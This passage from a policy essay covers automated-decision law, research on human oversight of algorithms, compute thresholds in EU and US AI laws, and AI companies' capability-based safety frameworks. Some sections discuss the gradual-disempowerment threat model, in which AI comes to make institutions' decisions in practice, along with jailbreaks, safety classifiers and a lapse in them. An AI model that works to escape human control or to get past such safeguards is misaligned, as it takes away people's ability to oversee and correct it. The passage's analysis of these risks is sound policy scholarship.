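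The word "solely" seems to let an organisation escape the article merely by having an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

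The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The CJEU therefore held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision. Had it ruled otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 because it did not refuse the loan, and the bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

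The ruling could matter for official decisions too. If a welfare office buys fraud scores from a contractor and stops payments to nearly everyone with a high score, the contractor is in much the same position as SCHUFA. The ruling's effect is less clear if the office calculates the scores itself. Its officials would know how the system worked, so the gap that worried the judges would be smaller, and the office could argue that its staff really do review each case.

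Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one scholar's criticism that the ruling replaces a clear question, whether a human took part, with a vague one about how much their part mattered. This is a real drawback, because an applicant can rarely find out how often a bank departs from its scores. But the clear question was easy to evade. Unusually for a rule about AI, the ruling makes Article 22 more likely to apply as scores become more accurate, because banks then have better reasons to follow them closely.

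### Britain's new rule and the EU's proposal

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22, which generally prohibited significant decisions by machine. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, generally permits them, so an organisation no longer has to fit one of the old exceptions. The organisation must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

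Two restrictions remain. Organisations can automate decisions that use sensitive data, such as someone's health, religion or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent, or with a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. They also cannot automate significant decisions if their legal ground for using the data is "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground that covers purposes such as preventing crime.

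In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change does not apply to earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, began consulting on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

The British law is stricter than the old text in one respect. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so an employee who approves everything unread should not count as meaningful involvement. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring what counts as meaningful in particular cases, and they could use these to exclude rubber-stamping or to accept it. The Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not entirely automated if a human had an opportunity to accept,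 reject or influence them.

Parliament openly relaxed the data protection rule, so this is a formal change. It does not by itself let a computer use an official's powers, because the law on public powers is separate from data protection law. If a British statute requires a minister to be "satisfied" of something and a computer makes the decision, there is still a question of whether anyone was satisfied.

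The EU's own changes are smaller and not yet law. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, published on 19 November 2025, would amend several digital laws. According to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, it would let organisations automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a bank that wants to use the contract exception may have to explain why a human could not make the decision.

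The Commission also wanted to restructure Article 22, but member states resisted. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop this restructuring in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a later draft that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. That draft moves the clarification about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that guides judges but is not binding.

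The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, so Article 22 still applies unchanged. Even the Commission's version would affect banks and insurers more than governments, because officials rarely make decisions under a contract with the person concerned.

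### Green's critique of human oversight

All these rules assume that a human who takes part will improve decisions or at least catch bad ones. Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies from around the world and found two problems with them.

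Green's first objection is that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of how the algorithm works do not reliably help. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight itself warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Green's second objection is political. Requiring a human to approve each decision makes it easier for an agency to justify buying a flawed system and then blame the human when it goes wrong.

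Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review and reject the plan. These requirements would slow down harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. But requiring evidence about the particular job is right, because the results of oversight vary a great deal.

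### What happens when people review algorithms

One of the larger recent experiments supports Green's first objection. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI. Some participants used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair.

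The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. People who chose without AI showed less gender bias, although they had other biases. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. They were not public officials, but officials who review benefit claims or job applications face a similar task. Discrimination is also especially hard to notice in a single case, because each recommendation can look reasonable and the pattern appears only across hundreds of them.

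Three Dutch experiments found less deference to algorithms than Green might expect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow a prediction more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a human expert. They found no such difference in the first study (605 participants), the second (904 participants) or the third (1,345 civil servants).

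In the second study, people followed advice more often when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The results are only partly reassuring, because they show that people do not defer to algorithms more than to experts, but an official who defers to both is still not making the decision.

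Evidence from real decisions is more favourable to human oversight. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to override a score. Cheng and colleagues (2022) later compared the same office's decisions with those the algorithm alone would have made. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation would have been 20 percent under the algorithm alone, but was 9 percent under the staff.

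Unlike the professionals in the European experiment, the call workers knew things that the score left out, because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary has nothing to compare it with.

Judges deciding on bail also have information of their own, but they use it with mixed success. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in a randomly chosen half, approximately, of about 1,900 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the assessment did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, but that the algorithm would have done worse by itself. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied another American bail system and found that when judges overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than it would have, while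 the other 10 percent did better.

The Dane County algorithm was a simple points system based on facts such as age and criminal record, so a judge's success against it may not last against better AI. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) suggests why, since it found that humans working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the human alone did better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone did better. Most of these experiments measured only accuracy on a set task, which leaves out other reasons for having a human official, such as hearing someone's explanation.

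An agency could test whether its reviewers are still paying attention, which their signatures alone don't show. Airports do this by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording whether the screener reacts. A benefits office could add a few deliberately wrong recommendations to each official's caseload and correct them before they affected anyone. If officials caught 18 of 20, the office would know that their review was useful, but if they caught only two, it would know that they were making the decisions in name only.

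### Gradual disempowerment

Even if every reviewer passed such a test, people could still lose control of the institution as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this could happen without any AI seizing power or holding office. Governments, markets and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. A government that mistreats its population risks losing the cooperation it depends on.

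If AI did most of the work, states would depend less on their citizens. A state that collected its revenue from automated companies and relied on automated police would have less reason to listen to its citizens, even if they still voted. The effects could reinforce each other, because those who control the wealth could use it to influence politics and public opinion. Competition would discourage countries and companies from stopping, since those that insisted on slower human decisions could fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss of human influence could eventually become permanent.

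A ban on AI ministers would not prevent AI from effectively making a benefits ministry's decisions while humans hold every office. At first, AI might draft decisions for officials to check. Later, it might also summarise complaints for the minister, audit the drafts and propose changes to the rules. The minister could lawfully overrule any of this, but all her information about whether to do so would come from the same systems, and the staff who could have done the work without them would have retired.

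The argument identifies a real weakness in role-based bans, but it is a chain of predictions, several of which could be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through society over decades because organisations and laws change slowly. They predict that more and more human work will consist of directing and supervising AI. They also point out that control does not require a person to approve every output. Engineers already control dangerous systems by restricting what they can do, monitoring them, and building in ways to shut them down.

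On this view, the minister could keep control by hiring independent auditors, keeping enough trained staff to run the service by hand, and occasionally switching the system off to prove that the staff can do so. This is a good answer for a single ministry, but a less convincing one to the argument about taxes and armies, because a government that no longer needed its citizens would also have less reason to pay for these precautions.

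Germany's experience gives some support to both sides. Nine years after Germany legalised fully automated decisions, it still makes few outside taxation, which fits the prediction of slow change. But software that advises officials has spread much further under the same law, and officials who have come to rely on it still sign the decisions.

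## Compute thresholds and risk categories in legislation

A rule that a human must make a decision applies whether the software used is a spreadsheet or the best AI model. Laws on catastrophic risk need a way to identify the most capable models, and the main laws use training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois use 10^26.

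### How developers count training compute

One way to estimate the compute used to train a language model is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold.

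The other way to estimate training compute is from the hardware and how long it runs. If 10,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second, and they run for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed, they do about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. That is over the European threshold but under the American one.

A developer has to reserve chips and choose the model's size in advance, so it can predict the total compute before training starts. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, for this reason, developers are expected under the AI Act's recitals to know early that they will cross the threshold. Compute is also hard to dispute. Honest testers can disagree about how dangerous a model is, but they are unlikely to disagree tenfold about how many chips ran for how long.

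According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's compute total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by getting rewards for good answers. The AI Act's recitals also count the compute used to generate artificial training data. Neither law counts the compute used to run the finished model.

### What the thresholds set off

| Law | Compute trigger | Main duties | Start |
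|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | All developers: short report on each new model, safety incidents reported within 15 days. Above $500 million in revenue: published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | January 2026 |
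| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Much the same as California, but incidents reported within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also a disclosure statement filed with the state | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Much the same as New York. Above $500 million: also a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

The three state laws are closely related. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

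Illinois followed in July, after SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The recent state laws share the figure of 10^26, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

These state laws forbid very little. A developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and one with more than $500 million in revenue must follow a safety framework that it writes itself. If such a developer finds that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its framework allows release with certain safeguards, the laws let it release the model with those safeguards.

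New York came closest to a real prohibition. The version of RAISE that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that text and rewrote the act without the ban. It forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mostly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

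The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns more than $500 million. The AI Act is stronger on both counts, since it requires developers to reduce the risks they find and lets the European Commission fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a model off the market.

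Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce the evidence that later regulation will need. On that view, if a threshold misses a dangerous model, the state fails both to limit the model and to learn about it.

Illinois's law, the newest of the four, requires independent audits of what developers report. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to California State Assembly staff, but the final law left them out. The Illinois requirement starts earlier than 2030. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no similar requirement.

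### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / r^t after t years. With a threefold fall each year, it takes about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. A model over every threshold in the table would then have an equally able successor under all of them.

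The assumption of a threefold fall has some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, though they do not all measure the same thing. One, from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), is based on the falling price of running models, which is only indirect evidence about the cost of training them.

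A newer estimate is much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher at the group, which collects data on AI trends, puts the fall at about tenfold a year once all stages of training are included. The researcher gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The effect on the thresholds depends heavily on where in that range it lies:

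| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years (from 10^26) | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At the central estimate, an ability that first appears in a model just over the American threshold will be available about a year later in a model just under the European one. Legislatures rarely amend a technical definition that quickly.

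Published estimates for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The range is wide because the evidence is poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can use them to track a long trend. Epoch's researcher thinks "several times a year" is well supported but does not trust any particular number.

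It is also unclear how well these rates apply to smaller developers, because some improvements help more when a training run is large. In one experiment that Epoch describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique yields a 4-fold gain at 10^25 operations but only 1.1-fold at 10^20. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, a company with a modest budget cannot copy last year's best model as cheaply as the table implies.

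Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains in training efficiency directly at small scale. They combined each year's publicly known training methods with each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

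That is at the bottom of Epoch's range, but the experiment left out everything companies do after the first stage of training and any methods they keep secret. It also used a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to reach 10^24, so neither it nor the transformer experiment tested models near the legal thresholds. A threefold yearly fall is therefore a cautious assumption, and it is enough to make a threshold outdated within the life of an ordinary statute.

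### The acceleration in OpenAI's data

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures suggesting that progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, has sped up. They show each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

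The loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when its methods improve, so the compute needed for a given ability is not necessarily falling seven times as fast. Separating the two effects in OpenAI's figures would require knowing how much compute each model used. But if better methods account for part of the acceleration, Epoch's estimate, which predates the data, may now be too low.

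Some researchers doubt that the faster rate will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved its problems and could apply two years of saved-up research at once, which would make the steep part of the graph a period of catching up. Others question the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. The blog's author doubts Ord's explanation. Data from one company over less than a year cannot settle either question, but the case for expecting thresholds to go out of date does not depend on the answers.

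OpenAI's chief scientist published the figures because he wants companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) uses "perplexity", the same measure on a different scale. Loss has one clear advantage over compute as a legal trigger, because it improves when training methods do. A METR employee quoted by the blog called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

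But loss would do badly on some of the criteria that California set for its definitions. A developer can forecast it but cannot know it exactly before training, and outsiders cannot check it without access to the model. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their loss figures hard to compare. Finally, loss covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A legal limit based on loss would have treated the two models almost the same.

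Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises a similar objection on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures to cover what it misses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises another Anthropic concern, that limiting the first stage of training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

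### Reasoning and distillation

The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 comes mostly from later training and from reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason.

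Compute thresholds count the reinforcement learning used to train a reasoning model but not the extra time the model spends thinking once it is in use. The same model might answer a chemistry question in two seconds for one customer and spend a day on it for another. It has the same legal status in both cases, although the second customer gets much more help.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that companies began using more reinforcement learning and more compute at run time within the same few months, so it is hard to say how much of the recent progress comes from thinking time. One of the paper's four measures showed no acceleration, perhaps because that test allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

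Distillation is a more direct way around a threshold. A developer trains a large model, then trains a small one on its outputs. The small model gains much of the large one's ability for far less compute. Epoch's example is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of the performance of the model it learned from and took 3 percent of the compute to train. At that ratio, distilling a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 3 × 10^24. DistilBERT is old and tiny by current standards, so the ratio for a modern model could be different.

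An early text of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The rewritten act dropped the clause. California counts the compute a developer uses to change an existing model, but training a new small model on a large one's answers probably doesn't count as changing the large one. For Europe, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose if the original did. That status carries only basic duties, such as documentation, and not the duties for systemic risk.

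### Ordinary models above the threshold

Growth in training compute causes the opposite problem. Epoch finds that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest training run today used 10^27 operations and growth continued at that pace, the largest run in three years would use about 1.25 × 10^29. A company could then train a model with a thousandth of the leader's compute and still exceed the American threshold.

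A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance each year, so a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $30 million in three years. A compute threshold that at first applies to a handful of laboratories could eventually reach a supermarket chain training its own customer-service model.

The state laws partly address this by reserving most duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use spending on AI development over the previous 36 months instead of revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

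The early version of RAISE also set a cost threshold, covering a model only if its training compute had cost more than $100 million. This would have kept ordinary models exempt as prices fell, but it would also have exempted dangerous models once they became cheap to train.

The AI Act has no revenue test for its systemic-risk duties, so it relies on exceptions. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations can try to show that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk. The threshold is therefore a presumption, and it leaves room for the disputes over capabilities that a simple number was meant to avoid.

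### Powers to change the thresholds

The AI Act's compute threshold is designed to be updated. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, so the models it covers may change over time. Under the consolidated text in the Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must adjust the threshold if better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. This does not require a new act of Parliament, but Parliament or the member states can object.

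The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, and the compute. Designation is the best available way to address distillation, since it lets the Commission act on a small model that proves unusually capable. But someone has to notice the model first, and developers below the threshold do not have to report the tests that would reveal its capabilities.

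The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25, and there is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model. At Epoch's central rate, the compute needed for a given ability fell about a hundredfold between August 2024, when the Act became law, and the date of that text.

The American states gave their officials less power. According to a California Legislature analysis, when SB 53 was a bill, its author told colleagues that it would let the Attorney General adjust its scope to keep up with technology. Under the final law, the Department of Technology conducts a yearly review but can only recommend changes, which legislators must then pass. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. New York's new AI office will report every year from 2028 and can suggest updates. It can add reporting duties by regulation, but the act does not expressly let it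 change the definition of a frontier model.

### The AI Act's categories of use

Most of the AI Act regulates AI systems by their use rather than by compute, and it bans a few uses outright. Companies and governments may not use AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, to build databases of faces by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, or to score people on their social behaviour when this leads to unjustified treatment. Employers and schools may not use it to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

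The next category is high-risk uses. Some involve AI as a safety component of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices and lifts. The rest are on a list covering eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, welfare benefits, policing and border control. Developers must manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and design these systems so that people can oversee them.

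Risk categories based on use avoid a problem with compute thresholds, which can become outdated as training becomes more efficient. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk however many operations its developer used to train it, and so is a distilled copy.

But the list itself can go out of date. The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas, so it probably could not add procurement systems like Albania's Diella. A listed system is also exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into a standard format, and does not profile people. As AI gets better at preparing decisions, more of the actual choice will be made in steps that a company can describe as preparation.

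General-purpose AI makes the categories harder to apply. A manager who asks an ordinary AI office assistant to pick the five best applicants from a folder has started a high-risk use with one sentence. Under the Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties. The rule is sensible in principle, but the company may not know that it has done so, and a regulator is even less likely to know.

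### Article 14 and the postponement

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the system, override it and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

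This demands more than a rule requiring a human signature, but it does not require evidence that overseers can do the job, which Ben Green called for. A bank could comply by training its staff and giving them an override button, even if nobody had pressed the button in a year.

Article 14 has not started to apply, so nobody yet knows how it works in practice. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties, alongside its data protection proposal. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by late July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

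The postponement, a formal change, removed the main protections for at least 16 months in which employers, banks and welfare offices have been adopting much better AI. It left Europe's 10^25 compute threshold in force, although progress in AI makes that threshold less accurate every year and the postponed high-risk duties should become outdated more slowly.

### The revoked order and the federal override

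The federal government set a compute threshold before any state did. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The lower threshold was a sensible way to cover small models with one dangerous ability, but no state law copied it.

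President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. That left little time for better training methods to make the order's compute threshold obsolete. Because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without Congress, such an order is a weak way to set a lasting limit.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. Under the order, states that had them could also lose some broadband funding. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state statute, so SB 53 took effect as planned in January 2026.

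Congress could override the states by passing its own law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July 2026 they introduced part of it as a separate bill that would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Neither appears to have become law.

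California's SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, and directs the Department of Technology to follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. A federal law could therefore replace the state duties and still use training compute to decide which models are covered. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a federal bill, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 executive order.

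## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

Training compute is an indirect measure of what a model can do. The leading AI companies also test directly for dangerous abilities and have published frameworks that link the results to safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for later regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

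### How a threshold works

The three frameworks share a basic method. The company names an ability that could lead to severe harm, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot rule this out, the company must have certain safeguards in place before release. Some versions have also required a halt to development until the safeguards are ready.

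OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets a warning level below each one to leave time to prepare.

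Capability thresholds avoid the main weakness of compute thresholds, because testers can see what a small distilled model does even if it took little compute to train. But the company chooses which ability to test, runs the test and judges the result for its own product.

### Help with biological weapons

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets one threshold at AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

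Because testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, they use substitutes such as laboratory questions and planning exercises. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Someone with a good plan is still far from having a weapon, because laboratory work takes practical skill.

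Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The main protections are classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. The plans on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) also include slower monitoring afterwards, exemptions for vetted users, and a rapid response to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Other measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

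The other two companies reached the same point within three months. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution, and in August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's warning level.

The companies set the threshold before any model was near it, and they put protections in place when models got close. This is the best evidence that a capability threshold can keep its effect as AI improves. The protections also have drawbacks, since classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biology questions. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

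However, safeguards can fail even after a threshold has triggered them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### What the revisions changed

The companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and often do. Anthropic's has had nine versions in less than three years. The table lists the main changes.

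| Revision | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Fixed tests; three-month testing interval, now six |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reports on safeguards; risks from misaligned models inside the company | Persuasion as a tracked risk; new clause on rivals |
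| Anthropic, May 2025 | None | Protection of weights against sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation | None of note |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; public safety goals | Promise to pause whatever competitors do |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public notice of redactions in risk reports | Narrower threshold for automated research |

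Some of the loosening makes sense. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in 2024 because the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. A fixed test is as likely to go out of date as a fixed number of operations. Other changes followed small failures to comply. A 2024 review found that Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. The company replied that the delay had produced better tests, and it doubled the interval between rounds.

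On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the people the standard had to stop. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. That reasoning may be right, but the timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic had set the stricter standard when it did not yet have to meet it.

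The second change, to the threshold for automated research, came on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the models in Anthropic's next risk report. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it doubles the pace of AI progress. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of AI by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so the multiplier becomes 9 × 9, or 81.

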